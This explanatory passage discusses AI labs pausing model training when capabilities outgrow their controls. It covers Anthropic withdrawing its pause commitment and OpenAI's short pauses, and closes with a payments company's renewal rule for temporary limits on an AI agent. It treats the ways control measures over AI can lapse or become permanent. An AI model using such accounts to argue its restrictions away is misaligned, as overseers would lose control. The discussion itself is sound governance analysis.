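Competition makes stopping harder. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its August pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were good enough to carry on, while both companies were preparing to list on the stock market. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had once committed to pausing training if a model outgrew its controls, but withdrew that commitment in February. The argument for withdrawing it is that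 if a careful developer stops alone, a careless one may take the lead. Anthropic now wants a verifiable way for the industry to slow down together.

The argument is stronger for long pauses than for short ones. OpenAI's pauses in training lasted two weeks and 11 days, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra 16 days after announcing the first. It does not seem to have lost much ground to competitors. But a company that fears its competitors may also choose restart conditions it can meet quickly, and outsiders cannot tell whether a short pause reflects fast repairs or easy conditions.

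Some temporary limits lapse because a manager with a deadline asks for one exception, then another, until staff forget that the limit exists. Others become permanent because people risk blame for lifting a restriction but not for leaving it in place. To prevent both, the payments company gives every limit a date by which the executive must renew, change or lift it in writing. If she does nothing, the limit stays and the decision passes to the director who chairs the audit committee. At the first review, she finds that nobody can explain why the agent has been unable to read configuration files since its first week. Several of the faults it missed were in those files.
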